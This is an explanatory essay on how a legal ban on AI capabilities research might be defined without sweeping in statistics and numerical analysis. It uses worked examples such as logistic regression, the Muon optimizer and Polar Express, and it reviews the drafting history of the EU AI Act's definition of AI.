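# Defining prohibited AI research without banning statistics, optimization and computer science

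## What a ban on AI research would have to separate

Proposals to halt advanced artificial intelligence (AI) usually target the largest training runs, the computations that fit a model to its data. Some would also restrict AI capabilities research, which is work intended to make AI systems able to do more, or to reach the same ability at lower cost. This research is hard to define because it shares most of its mathematics with statistics, signal processing, ordinary software and numerical optimization (the search for values that make some quantity as small or as large as possible). A definition that is too broad would outlaw work such as a hospital statistician's, while one that is too narrow would let an AI laboratory continue its research under another description.

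The most detailed case for restricting research comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts a treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would cap training runs, track AI chips and prohibit research that advances toward artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI that far exceeds humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Scher and colleagues believe that ASI built too early could lead to human extinction, and they want a halt that may last decades. On September 3, 2026, US Sen. Bernie Sanders's office announced a bill in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. According to the sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would forbid anyone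 to develop or deploy ASI, pause "advanced AI development" until a new federal regulator has rules in place, and punish violations with up to 20 years in prison. The summary refers to development, which may or may not include research.

Scher and colleagues argue that a cap on computing power is not enough, because AI also improves through better algorithms. By their figures, steady improvements cut the computation needed for a given ability about threefold a year, so a cap that catches dangerous training runs today would eventually have to cover home computers. They add that progress also comes in jumps, with little warning for inspectors, and that a different approach to AI might need far less hardware from the start. They concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", and they hope for a restriction with "negligible collateral damage outside of AI". Whether anyone can write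 such a rule depends on how cleanly AI research can be separated from neighbouring fields.

### From logistic regression to deep learning

Logistic regression is a standard statistical method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. Doctors use it for risk scores and banks for credit decisions. Ting (2025), in *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy*, teaches it with a problem from sky surveys: given a few measurements of an object, is it a galaxy or a star? The method multiplies each measurement by a weight and adds up the products, together with a constant called the bias. It then passes the sum through the sigmoid function, an S-shaped curve that squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1:

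z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b

y = σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here x₁ and x₂ are the measurements, w₁ and w₂ the weights, b the bias, and y the estimated probability that the object is a galaxy. To find good weights, the astronomer needs a measure of how badly the present ones do. Let t be 1 for a true galaxy and 0 for a true star. The usual loss for one object is the cross-entropy:

L = −[t ln y + (1 − t) ln(1 − y)]

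The loss is close to zero when the model gives the right answer a high probability, and it grows without limit as the model becomes confident of the wrong one. No formula yields the best weights directly, so a computer approaches them step by step. Gradient descent works out how the loss changes with each weight, then moves every weight a little way in the direction that lowers it. For logistic regression the slope is simply the error times the measurement, and the step is

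new w = w − η(y − t)x

where η, the learning rate, sets how far to move. The bias follows the same rule with x set to 1.

Suppose a galaxy (t = 1) has measurements x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1, and the model starts with weights of 0.5 and −1 and a bias of 0. The weighted sum is 0.5 × 2 − 1 × 1 = 0, and the sigmoid of 0 is 0.5, so the model gives the object a 0.5 probability of being a galaxy. The loss is −ln 0.5, or about 0.693. The error y − t is −0.5, so the slopes are −1 for the first weight, −0.5 for the second and −0.5 for the bias. With a learning rate of 0.1, the new weights are 0.6 and −0.95, and the new bias is 0.05. The weighted sum plus the bias is now 0.30, which raises the probability to about 0.574 and lowers the loss to about 0.554. A real fit averages the slopes over many objects and repeats the step until the loss stops falling.

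The galaxy model is a statistical model, and it is also a neural network with a single neuron. An artificial neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a bias and applies a nonlinear function. When that function is the sigmoid, the neuron has the same formula as logistic regression.

One neuron can only separate its cases with a straight line (or, with more measurements, a flat surface). It therefore cannot learn a pattern as simple as "exactly one of two switches is on". Three of them can represent it. Let x₁ and x₂ each be 0 or 1, and compute

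h₁ = σ(20x₁ + 20x₂ − 10)

h₂ = σ(20x₁ + 20x₂ − 30)

y = σ(20h₁ − 20h₂ − 10)

The value h₁ is close to 1 when at least one switch is on, and h₂ is close to 1 only when both are. The output y is then close to 1 when exactly one is on and close to 0 otherwise. Each line is a logistic regression, and the last takes its inputs from the other two. The neurons in the middle form a hidden layer. A deep network repeats the arrangement many times over, each layer computing

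hₗ = f(Wₗhₗ₋₁ + bₗ)

from the layer before it, where Wₗ is a table of weights and f is the sigmoid or some other nonlinear function. (Without f the construction would be pointless, since weighted sums of weighted sums collapse into a single weighted sum.) For a yes-or-no question the loss is still the cross-entropy above, and training still consists of small steps downhill.

A lawyer could try to define where statistics ends by the presence of hidden layers, the shape of the loss, or the size of the model, but none of these is a good boundary. A rule based on hidden layers would also cover the three-line switch example. The loss for logistic regression has a single basin, so small enough steps lead toward the best weights. Hidden layers generally remove that guarantee, but Gaussian mixture models, a textbook method for finding clusters in data, lack it too. The number of layers or weights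 is a matter of degree. Even a typical large language model uses logistic regression in its final layer, with tens of thousands of outcomes instead of two, to assign a probability to every possible next word.

Teachers of machine learning present it as continuous with statistics. Ting describes its methods as natural extensions of the statistics that astronomers have long used. Hanada (2026), in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, leads students from coin tosses and least squares to reasoning models, and tells them that classifying images has conceptually "no difference from the simple fits" of a line or curve through points. In practice, a frontier language model is enormously larger than a star classifier, does far more, and comes from people with other aims. But a lawmaker who wants to use those differences has to write them into the rule, because they do not appear in the equations.

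### Borrowed methods

Some of the methods used to train neural networks also came from other fields. Augustin-Louis Cauchy described gradient descent in 1847, intending it for astronomical calculations. Reverse-mode differentiation, which computes the slopes for all of a network's weights in one backward pass through the calculation, appears in Seppo Linnainmaa's 1970 thesis on the build-up of rounding errors. Neural-network researchers made it famous in the 1980s as backpropagation. Weather services use the same idea, called adjoint methods, to fit a forecast's starting conditions to observations.

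State-space models came from control theory and signal processing. They summarize the past of a system in a list of numbers, the state s, and update it whenever a new input u arrives:

sₜ = Asₜ₋₁ + Buₜ

Engineers in the 1960s tracked spacecraft with linear state-space equations, which use matrices A and B to compute a system's next state from its current state and input. In the 2020s, AI researchers built language models by learning these matrices through training and adding nonlinear layers between the linear steps. A faster way to run the equations on long inputs would improve filters for radar or heart monitors and, quite possibly, language models too. Banning the technique by name would therefore restrict both uses, while a ban that named only "AI" would leave researchers to guess whether it covered their work.

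### Idea, publication, experiment, system

"Research" covers several activities, and a rule can restrict one without restricting the others. Suppose a mathematician devises a new way of choosing the steps in gradient descent. The idea may be a few lines of algebra and a proof that the steps reach a minimum sooner. The mathematician may publish it as a paper or as code. Researchers may test it, say by training two small networks, one with the old steps and one with the new, and comparing their losses. Finally, a company may use it to train a system that people can run.

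A ban on training large systems would still let researchers work out the mathematics of a method, publish it and test it in small experiments. A ban on publication would keep the method from outsiders, but the laboratory that found it could go on using it. A ban on experiments would let theorists continue, although they might not get far. Ting compares deep learning to the steam engine, which worked for decades before thermodynamics explained it. If the comparison holds, banning experiments would slow the field more than banning theoretical work. It would also be easier to enforce, since experiments, unlike proofs, leave traces on chips and in electricity bills.

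Scher and colleagues argue for restricting research because they fear better methods, and a method exists as an idea before anyone builds a system with it. By their reasoning, a rule that applies only to trained systems therefore comes too late. Restricting the idea itself would be early enough, but at that stage a contribution to AI may look exactly like a contribution to numerical analysis.

### Four kinds of definition

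Whichever activity a rule targets, its wording has to pick out the AI cases, which it can do by topic, scale, function or intent. The scale phrase below uses the ceiling proposed by Scher and colleagues, and the other sample phrases are illustrations. A FLOP (floating-point operation) is a single arithmetic step.

| Kind of definition | What the rule names | Sample phrase | Is the galaxy-and-star model inside? |
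|---|---|---|---|
| Topic-based | A field or technique | "research on machine learning" | Yes |
| Scale-based | A quantity, usually training computation | "training above 10²⁴ FLOP" | No, by a huge margin |
| Function-based | What the research or the resulting system does | "research that raises the general capability of AI systems" | No, though a better way of fitting it might be |
| Intent-based | What the researcher is trying to achieve | "research undertaken to create superintelligence" | Only if the astronomer has unusual plans |

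Topic, scale, function and intent require different evidence. An inspector can judge the topic from a paper's abstract and the scale from records of chip use. Judging function requires forecasting what the work will make possible, or testing it afterward. Judging intent requires knowing the researchers' purposes, which may differ within a team and change during a project.

A drafter can combine a subject with a computation threshold, as in "machine learning research using more than a stated amount of computation." This rule is narrower than one using either condition alone, but it is also easier to escape, because a researcher needs to fall outside only one of the two conditions. An explicit exception, or carve-out, also narrows a rule, but it adds a second definition that can itself be too wide or too narrow.

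### What makes a legal definition good

Lawyers have worked on this problem mostly for AI products. Schuett (2019), in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, drew six requirements for a definition from European and American legal principles. A definition must not cover cases that do not need regulation given the purpose of the rule (over-inclusion) or miss cases that do (under-inclusion). It should be precise enough to settle whether a case falls under it, and understandable, at least in principle, to people without expert knowledge. It should also be practical, so that an official can apply it with little effort and the information usually at hand, and flexible enough to survive technical change.

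A ban on AI research can be overbroad, catching work it was not meant to stop, or under-inclusive, missing work it was meant to stop. Under-inclusive wording also allows evasion, where people continue the targeted work in a form the wording does not cover. Weitzel, in *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of a hypothetical law on abusive images. If its drafters had defined AI by the image-generation technique common in 2018, generative adversarial networks, the law would have missed the diffusion models that had replaced them by 2024. Researchers did not make that change to avoid a law, but a ban would give them a reason to switch methods deliberately.

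Existing definitions of AI do badly on these tests. Schuett found them highly over-inclusive and vague, and advised legislators not to use the term "AI" to set the scope of a law. Weitzel later collected one hundred definitions from 62 jurisdictions and international bodies, and judged that a quarter of the jurisdictions had wording that would cover a dollar-store calculator. This difficulty has already delayed government work. New York City set up a task force on automated decision systems in 2017, and O'Shaughnessy (2022), in *One of the Biggest Problems in Regulating AI*, reports that a city agency objected that the proposed definition might include formulas in spreadsheets. After eighteen months, the task force had narrowed its goal to deciding which systems should be subject to oversight.

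Whether a definition is too broad depends on the law's purpose. O'Shaughnessy recommends a broad scope by default, because simple statistics can harm people as much as deep learning can. He cites the British grading algorithm of 2020, which relied on decades-old methods and still produced results that students and parents found unfair. His advice is sound for a law against unfair decisions, but the same broad wording would be a mistake in a law against creating superintelligence, which does not need to cover grading formulas.

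Schuett wants legislators to replace the term "AI" with what causes the risk: a technical approach, an application or a capability. He thinks all three can be precise, understandable and practicable, but only applications avoid over-inclusiveness, since a rule on, say, facial recognition by the police targets the use that worries people. Technical approaches and capabilities each cover both too much and too little. He therefore prefers to combine elements, as in a rule for facial recognition systems in law enforcement that use supervised learning (learning from labelled examples).

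A ban on capabilities research cannot use most of this. It targets general ability, which has no particular application, so it cannot define its scope by application, the best-scoring of the three categories. Schuett saw this problem when he considered artificial general intelligence, AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. He doubted that anyone could define generality without vagueness, and suggested naming capabilities that might lead to it, such as a system's ability to repeatedly improve its own performance. He also overstates how easy it is to tell which technical approach a system uses. The galaxy model plainly uses supervised learning, but whether it counts as a neural network depends on which textbook's definition a judge adopts.

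Casey and Lemley (2020), in *You Might Be a Robot*, doubt that a right definition of AI exists. They argue that even careful definitions risk being overbroad, underinclusive or soon irrelevant. In one of their examples, reported by Insurance Journal (2019), a surprising number of refrigerators are technically "federal interest computers" under an American cybersecurity statute of the 1980s. They mainly propose regulating conduct instead of things, or "verbs, not nouns". Congress did roughly this in 2016 when it acted against ticket-scalping software by restricting the circumvention of security measures on ticket websites, without trying to define a scalper bot.

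The remedy works for tickets because the harmful act is visible and has few innocent versions. AI researchers prove theorems, write programs, train models, measure results and publish, and statisticians do all of these every week. A function-based definition comes closest to following the advice, since raising general capability is at least something that a person does, but the effect may show only long after the work. Casey and Lemley would also leave hard cases to courts and, where a definition is unavoidable, have regulators write it and keep it short-lived. That helps a rule keep up with the technology, but it is a poor fit for long prison terms, because a researcher needs to know before starting a project whether it is a crime. Under American constitutional law, a statute violates due process if it is so vague that people of ordinary intelligence must guess at its meaning.

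No wording will be exact, so a legislator has to decide whether to err toward a definition that is too broad or one that is too narrow. Weitzel would accept one that is too broad where missing a powerful system would be very harmful, as with autonomous weapons, and one that is too narrow where the stakes are low or false alarms do serious damage. For superintelligence, anyone who takes the extinction risk seriously will want a broad definition, but its false alarms would affect scientists in fields that medicine, engineering and forecasting depend on.

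### Five test items

Five pieces of work serve as test cases for comparing definitions: logistic regression, a weather model and three algorithms. The first two should be easy to classify. Logistic regression is ordinary statistics, and Scher and colleagues say they want carve-outs for safe, application-specific AI, which should cover a weather model. The three algorithms are harder because each has uses far from AI but could count as capabilities research to the extent that it makes training cheaper.

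- Logistic regression, the method worked through above.
- A matrix-orthogonalization routine, which turns a table of numbers into a nearby one whose columns are at right angles, and which serves both numerical analysts and people who train language models.
- A faster matrix-multiplication algorithm, which saves arithmetic in the operation that dominates neural-network training and also runs through scientific computing.
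- A new linear-programming algorithm, which finds the best plan under constraints that are all weighted sums, as in airline scheduling.
- A machine-learned weather model, a neural network that learns from past weather records and produces forecasts and nothing else.

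## A matrix routine that is both numerical analysis and AI research

One of the five test items is a matrix-orthogonalization routine that numerical analysts developed around 1970 and improved over the following decades for purposes unrelated to AI. In 2024 AI researchers built it into Muon, a method for training neural networks, and several Chinese laboratories have since used Muon to train large language models. Every step of this history is public, so readers can look for the point at which a rule against AI capabilities research should have begun to apply.

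### The polar factor

A matrix is a table of numbers, and multiplying a point's coordinates by it moves the point. However complicated the movement looks, it always breaks down into a rotation, a stretch along each axis and another rotation (either rotation may include a mirror reflection). The singular value decomposition writes this as

M = UΣVᵀ

where Vᵀ and U are the rotations and Σ holds the amounts of stretching, the singular values. (The superscript T means that rows and columns change places.) Setting every singular value to 1 removes the stretching and leaves the polar factor:

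polar(M) = UVᵀ

The polar factor is the matrix closest to M among those whose columns have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another. For example, the matrix with rows (0, −0.5) and (2, 0) doubles horizontal lengths, halves vertical ones and then makes a quarter turn. Its singular values are 2 and 0.5, and its polar factor, with rows (0, −1) and (1, 0), makes only the quarter turn.

This is useful wherever someone wants the rotation without the distortion. An engineer with two scans of the same machine part can centre both, multiply one table of matched points by the transpose of the other, and take the polar factor of the product. That factor is the rotation that best aligns the scans. Computer animators use the polar factor to separate a shape's turning from its stretching. Quantum chemists use it to replace a set of overlapping electron orbitals with the nearest set that does not overlap.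 *The Polar Express* (Amsel, Persson and colleagues, 2025) also lists simulations of quarks on a grid as a use.

Computing U, Σ and V in full is slow, especially on GPUs, the chips that train neural networks. The Newton–Schulz iteration avoids it. It starts with X equal to M, scaled down so that no singular value exceeds 1, and then repeats one step:

X → 1.5X − 0.5XXᵀX

If X is UΣVᵀ, then XXᵀX is UΣ³Vᵀ, so each step leaves U and V unchanged and turns each singular value x into 1.5x − 0.5x³. A singular value of 0.5 becomes about 0.688, and further steps take it to 0.869, 0.975 and 0.999. A value of exactly 1 stays at 1. Very small values converge slowly because they grow by only about half at each step.

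Numerical analysts later moved on to iterations that also invert matrices and, when properly scaled, make faster progress in the early steps. But as Amsel and colleagues explain, GPUs are poorly suited to inverting matrices and are best at multiplying them. AI researchers therefore went back to the older method.

### How Muon uses it

An optimizer is the rule that turns the slopes of the loss into changes in the weights. The standard one for language models has been AdamW, a refinement of gradient descent that keeps running averages for every weight and sets the size of each weight's step separately. Muon instead handles all the weights that connect one layer to the next as a single matrix W. At each training step it computes the matrix of slopes G, blends it into a running average M (the momentum), and moves the weights along the polar factor of that average:

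M ← βM + (1 − β)G

W ← W − η polar(M)

Here β is typically about 0.9 and η is the learning rate. If the momentum matrix had singular values of 2 and 0.5, ordinary gradient descent with momentum would move the weights four times as far in one direction as in the other. Muon moves them equally far in both, which keeps a few directions from dominating the learning.

Keller Jordan and colleagues released Muon, short for "momentum orthogonalized by Newton–Schulz", in 2024. They replaced the classical formula with 3.4445x − 4.7750x³ + 2.0315x⁵, which they found by numerical search. Singular values never settle at 1 under the new formula, but small ones rise quickly, and five rounds per training step are enough. Training still works with an error of 0.3 in a singular value, which would make the result useless to a chemist.

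### How much it saves

The first large test of Muon came from Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models. Liu, Su and colleagues (*Muon is Scalable for LLM Training*, 2025) trained language models of five sizes, from 399 million to 1.5 billion weights, on 9 to 39 billion tokens (pieces of words). They tuned the settings for AdamW, used the same settings for Muon, and fitted a curve of loss against training compute for each optimizer. Muon reached the same loss as AdamW with about 52 percent of the FLOP.

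They then trained a 16-billion-parameter model called Moonlight with Muon, and an otherwise identical model with AdamW. After 1.2 trillion tokens, Moonlight scored 37.2 against 29.3 on a programming test and 19.8 against 16.1 on a mathematics test. The two were about level on general knowledge (60.4 and 60.2), and the AdamW model scored higher on a test of mixed reasoning tasks, 45.3 to 43.2. Each model was trained only once, so the smaller differences mean little.

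Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) disputed savings of this size in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*. They found that many papers compare a new optimizer with a badly tuned AdamW. In one widely used recipe, correcting the learning rate alone made AdamW twice as fast. When they tuned eleven optimizers with equal care, Muon and its relatives were still the fastest, but their speedup over AdamW fell from 1.4-fold on models with 0.1 billion weights to 1.1-fold on models with 1.2 billion.

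Liu and colleagues had tuned AdamW, so the charge of a badly tuned baseline does not fit Moonshot well. The two teams also trained under different conditions. The 1.1-fold figure comes from models trained on eight times the usual amount of text for their size. But Moonshot's curves support part of the criticism. Loss scales as compute to the power −0.052 for Muon and −0.054 for AdamW, so AdamW would slowly catch up as runs grew.

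Later measurements differ. *Muon: Training and Trade-offs with Latent Attention and MoE* (2025) reports that Muon needs 48 to 52 percent of the FLOP that AdamW does, in line with Moonshot's result. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) finds a saving of only 10 to 15 percent in tokens. Some of the spread probably comes from batch size, the amount of text a model processes between updates. In *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026), Khona, Vavre and colleagues at the chip maker NVIDIA tested models of up to 72 billion parameters. With batches of up to 100 million tokens, Muon kept its quality while AdamW's deteriorated. Large clusters run best on large batches, so the biggest developers may gain the most from Muon.

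Fewer steps do not always mean less time, because each Muon step takes more computation. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) compares Muon with AdamW on two language models and two image models. Muon performed better in all 20 comparisons on equal data, but AdamW reached the same point in less time on the language models, where the standard Muon code took over half the training time. The overhead can be much smaller in large runs. Liu and colleagues report that the optimizer takes 1 to 3 percent as long as the main calculation, and NVIDIA measured a very small slowdown when training Kimi K2 on 256 of its chips.

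Developers evidently think the saving is real. Moonshot used a variant of Muon for Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that Zhipu and DeepSeek also used Muon to train GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4. Scher and colleagues estimate that better algorithms bring a threefold gain each year. At that rate, Moonshot's figure would equal about seven months of progress, and a 1.1-fold speed-up would equal about one month.

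### Polar Express

Amsel and colleagues, four mathematicians and computer scientists at New York University and the Flatiron Institute, set out to improve the iteration inside Muon. That iteration, Newton–Schulz, applies the same polynomial in every round. Their method changes the polynomial between rounds, because the best polynomial for a matrix with tiny singular values works poorly once all the values are near 1.

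Suppose every singular value lies between 0.001 and 1. The method finds the polynomial of a fixed degree that brings this whole interval as close to 1 as possible in the worst case. Applying that polynomial produces an interval closer to 1, and the method repeats the process on the new interval. Amsel and colleagues proved that this greedy choice achieves the smallest worst-case error possible for any sequence of polynomials of the same length and degree. The polynomials depend only on the starting interval, so a computer can calculate their coefficients once and store them.

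The table follows a singular value that starts at 0.01. It omits a small safety factor that Polar Express includes to guard against rounding errors. Each round of Newton–Schulz takes somewhat less computation than a round of the other methods, because its polynomial has degree 3 rather than 5.

| Round | Newton–Schulz | Jordan's polynomial | Polar Express |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.015 | 0.034 | 0.083 |
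| 2 | 0.022 | 0.118 | 0.339 |
| 3 | 0.034 | 0.400 | 1.227 |
| 4 | 0.051 | 1.093 | 0.894 |
| 5 | 0.076 | 0.699 | 1.103 |
| 6 | 0.114 | 1.116 | 1.000 |

Amsel and colleagues also trained versions of GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, on four H100 chips. For a model with 774 million weights trained on a billion tokens, Polar Express lowered the final loss from 3.398 under Jordan's polynomial to 3.340, with the same amount of computation per step. With ten billion tokens, it lowered the loss only from 2.921 to 2.913. When they computed the polar factor exactly, the loss was no better than with five or six rounds, and each training step took twice as long.

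### Where the work became AI research

| Year | Who | What they did | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970–71 | Kovářík; Björck and Bowie | Published Newton–Schulz and its higher-degree versions | Finding the nearest orthogonal matrix |
| 2014 | Chen and Chow | Rescaled the iteration in each round | Computing a related matrix function faster |
| 2022 | Lee and colleagues | Chained polynomials to approximate the sign of a number | Comparing encrypted numbers |
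| 2024 | Jordan and colleagues | Put the iteration into an optimizer | Training neural networks |
| 2025 | Liu and colleagues | Adapted the optimizer to large models | Training language models |
| 2025 | Amsel and colleagues | Proved which polynomials are best | Computing the polar factor, chiefly for Muon |

Judged by purpose, the first AI capabilities research in this table is the 2024 work by Jordan and colleagues. No one could reasonably have expected Kovářík to foresee language models. The 2025 work by Liu and colleagues is also plainly AI research.

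Polar Express is harder to classify. Its title and experiments concern Muon, so its stated purpose puts it in AI. But its central theorem is about approximating the number 1 with polynomials, a kind of problem Pafnuty Chebyshev studied in the 1850s, and does not mention neural networks. If the researchers had tested their method only on random matrices, the result would have been an ordinary numerical analysis paper, and any AI laboratory could still have copied the coefficients from it.

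Amsel and colleagues acknowledge in their 2025 paper that Chen and Chow's 2014 method is equivalent to the degree-3 version of theirs. A rule based on purpose would allow the 2014 manuscript and restrict the 2025 paper, although some of the mathematics is the same. A rule based on usefulness to AI would cover both, but nobody could have applied it in 2014 because Muon, the neural network optimizer that uses this kind of routine, did not exist yet.

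The only parts of Polar Express specific to AI are the GPT-2 runs and some adjustments for the low-precision arithmetic commonly used on AI chips. A rule restricting training experiments would have covered the GPT-2 runs but not the theorem. It would also have removed the evidence that the theorem was worth using, though a laboratory could have found that out itself in an afternoon.

### Two results from AlphaEvolve

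AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, is an AI system that searches for better programs. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes how it works. A person supplies instructions, a starting program and an evaluator that scores candidates. Language models propose changes to the code, the system runs and scores the new versions, and the best correct ones become starting points for the next round. Two of its early results concern matrix multiplication, so they are easy to confuse.

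One is a theorem about arithmetic. The school method multiplies two 4×4 matrices with 64 multiplications, four for each of the 16 entries. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, and applying it twice multiplies 4×4 matrices with 49. AlphaEvolve found a method for 4×4 complex matrices that needs 48. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), AlphaEvolve also improved on the best known method for 14 of the 54 matrix sizes tested and matched it for 38.

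Other researchers soon developed the scheme further. *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (2025) removes the need for complex numbers. *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (2026) gives a version with 48 multiplications and 204 additions, subtractions and scalings. When the matrix entries are single numbers, this is more work than the school method, which needs only 112 operations in all. The scheme is useful when each entry is itself a large block of numbers, because multiplying two blocks takes far more computation than adding them. Even then it uses only 2 percent fewer multiplications than Strassen's method, and AI chips have circuits built for the school method.

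The other result, a piece of engineering, did affect AI training. A chip cannot multiply two very large matrices at once, so software cuts them into tiles. Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that AlphaEvolve had found a better rule for choosing the tiles in code used to train its Gemini models. The code ran 23 percent faster on average, and Gemini's total training time fell by 1 percent. The new rule does not use the 48-multiplication scheme. At Scher and colleagues' rate, a 1 percent saving equals about three days of algorithmic progress, though it saves a lot of money on a training run of Gemini's size.

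An inspector looking for mathematics relevant to AI would probably have picked the 48-multiplication scheme, which drew worldwide attention but has no known effect on training. The tiling rule would have been much harder to find, because it contained no new theorem and Google had no need to publish it.

Theorists measure progress in matrix multiplication by an exponent, ω, such that multiplying two n×n matrices takes roughly n to the power ω steps when n is very large. The school method gives 3, Strassen's about 2.807, and AlphaEvolve's scheme about 2.792. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of results by an unreleased OpenAI model, includes a proof that ω is at most 9/4, a far larger advance than going from 49 multiplications to 48. But the exponent ignores constant factors, which can be so large that a method is never faster at the sizes that occur in a neural network. A result's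 importance to mathematicians is therefore a poor guide to its importance for AI.

### Linear programming and 3-SAT

In a linear program, the goal and the limits are both weighted sums. An airline planning its schedule, for example, may want to minimize the cost of its flights while staying within its supply of aircraft and crew hours. George Dantzig invented the simplex method for such problems in 1947 while working for the US Air Force, and Quanta Magazine's *Researchers Discover the Optimal Way to Optimize* (2025) describes it as still among the most widely used tools for logistics and supply-chain decisions. The limits enclose a many-sided solid, and the method moves along its edges from corner to corner until it reaches the best corner.

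The open question was whether linear programming has a strongly polynomial algorithm, meaning one whose limit on arithmetic operations depends only on the number of variables and constraints. Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that mathematicians have had an algorithm with a reasonable limit on its running time since Leonid Khachiyan's work on the ellipsoid method, but its number of arithmetic operations grows with the number of digits in the data. Writing the airline's costs to twenty decimal places instead of two would allow the method more operations, even with the same number of flights and crews. OpenAI released a strongly polynomial algorithm on November 24, 2026.

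Kalai (2026) reports in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* that on the same day OpenAI also released a disproof of a related conjecture about the solids. The conjecture held that a reasonably short path of edges always connects any two corners. Huiberts expects the disproof to have little practical relevance, partly because working simplex programs use many tricks that the conjecture leaves out. That judgment does not cover the new algorithm, whose guarantee does not determine how fast it runs in practice.

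The 3-SAT problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false satisfies every condition in a list, where each condition has three parts, such as "A is true, or B is true, or C is false". With 50 variables there are about a quadrillion choices. The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that every method needs exponentially many steps in the worst cases, at least about cⁿ for n variables and some fixed number c greater than 1. In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted it with an algorithm that, for every such c, however close to 1, takes fewer than cⁿ steps once n is large enough. Kowal (2026) notes in *30-letnia hipoteza do kosza?* that researchers may now have to re-examine the results that assumed the hypothesis.

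Fortnow (2026), in *Another Step Towards Optiland*, predicts that no version of the new algorithm will ever beat conflict-driven clause learning, the search technique in the programs engineers now use to solve such problems.

There seems to be no evidence yet that either result makes AI training cheaper. Both are only weeks old, so the lack of evidence is only a weak sign that they never will. But they have no obvious direct use in training, because gradient descent on a network's loss doesn't involve solving linear programs or 3-SAT problems.

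The 3-SAT result has one indirect connection to AI. Language models use a step called attention, which compares every token of the input with every other. In 2022 theorists showed that attention needs time that grows with the square of the input's length, unless a stronger form of the hypothesis is false. That stronger form has now been disproved too, so the 2022 proof no longer rules out a faster method, but it does not provide one. A lawmaker who wanted to restrict the 3-SAT work for its effect on AI would be basing the restriction on a faster method that nobody has invented.

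### The case for waiting until someone applies a result

Most results in these fields never affect AI. For example, as of October 7, 2026, *OpenAI Math Collection* listed 103 groups of results in 188 papers, on subjects such as graph colouring, card shuffling and a tile game called Snaky. A few concern operations that are also used in AI, including matrix multiplication and Fourier transforms. Experts would need a great deal of time to check all 188 papers for possible uses in AI, and they would probably find little.

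It would be much less burdensome to let the mathematics be published and review only its application to AI. The history of Muon supports this. Half a century of work on the polar factor did nothing for language models. Even after Jordan and colleagues built the optimizer, Liu and colleagues found that its advantage shrank as they scaled it up, until they added weight decay (which pulls every weight slightly toward zero) and adjusted the step sizes to the shape of each matrix. They also had to write new code to spread the work over many chips, as did Khona and colleagues at NVIDIA. Such projects take teams months of work on computing clusters and are easy to tell apart from numerical analysis, so a reviewer could have caught Muon at that stage without reading any papers on orthogonal matrices.

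The argument works less well for improvements to a method that is already in use. Polar Express is about twenty lines of code, and Amsel and colleagues designed it to replace the older routine with no other changes. A laboratory that trains with Muon could adopt it in minutes. Google's tiling rule was also a small change inside existing software. To catch either one, a reviewer would need access to the laboratory's code and the skill to recognize what a few new coefficients do. Stopping one laboratory would not stop the others, because the coefficients would already be published.

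## The European Union's attempt to keep statistics and optimization out of "AI"

A reviewer who waits until someone applies a result to AI still needs a definition of AI. The European Union, whose AI Act entered into force in August 2024, has made the fullest official attempt to define AI by technique. The Act regulates products and, as *Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues* (2025) notes, excludes AI systems developed purely for scientific research. But its drafters had the same difficulty as anyone drafting a research ban, because they wanted to cover machine learning without covering spreadsheets and opinion polls.

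### The list of 2021

The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the Act in April 2021. The draft classified a program as an AI system if its developers had used a technique listed in Annex I and it could produce outputs such as predictions or decisions for goals that people had set. The list covered machine learning, logic- and knowledge-based approaches such as expert systems (programs that apply rules collected from human specialists), and "Statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation, search and optimization methods".

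Those last few words covered much of applied mathematics. A hospital's risk score would have been AI if it used logistic regression, and so would an airline's scheduling program if it used linear programming. The Minimize Regret blog post *Everything is an AI Technique* (2021) praised the list because it included everything. *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?* (Poretschkin, 2026) reports that most critics objected mainly to the list's covering many conventional programs. Some also doubted that officials could update a list as fast as techniques changed.

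The governments of the member states, negotiating in the Council of the EU, changed the text in two steps. In November 2021 the Council of the European Union's *Presidency compromise text* (2021) added that an AI system must work out how to reach its goals by "learning, reasoning or modelling". The stated purpose was to exclude traditional software, but the list stayed. A year later the Council of the European Union (2022) removed statistics and optimization by narrowing the definition to machine learning and logic- and knowledge-based approaches, to give clear criteria for telling AI from "more classical software systems". However, according to Poretschkin, that draft's explanatory text named logistic regression as a machine-learning technique, so the definition still covered some statistical work.

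### Seven elements, one of which decides

The final Act has no list of techniques. The *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) divide the definition in Article 3(1) into seven elements. The last column of the table applies each element to an ordinary payroll program.

| Element | How the Commission reads it | Does a payroll program meet it? |
|---|---|---|
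| Machine-based | Runs on hardware and software | Yes |
| Varying levels of autonomy | Produces output without a person controlling every step | Yes |
| May adapt after deployment | Optional, because of the word "may" | Not needed |
| Explicit or implicit objectives | Goals in the code, or goals that its behaviour implies | Yes |
| Infers from its input how to generate outputs | Developers built it with AI techniques | No |
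| Outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions | Any of these | Yes, it decides an amount |
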